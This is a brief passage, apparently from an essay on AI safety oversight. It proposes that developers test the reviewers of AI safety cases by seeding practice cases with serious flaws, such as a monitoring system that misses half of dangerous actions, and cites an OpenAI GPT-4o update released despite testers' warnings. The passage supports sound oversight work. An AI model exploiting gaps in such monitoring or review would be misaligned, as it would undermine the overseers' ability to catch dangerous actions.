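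Even well-informed reviewers can make the wrong choice, as OpenAI did when it released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' warnings. A developer could test its reviewers, as it does its annotators, by putting a serious flaw into some practice safety cases, such as a monitoring system that misses half of the dangerous actions, and counting how often reviewers reject them. If they approve eight out of ten flawed cases, the company needs to give them more time, better evidence or more independence before it counts their approval as a safeguard.
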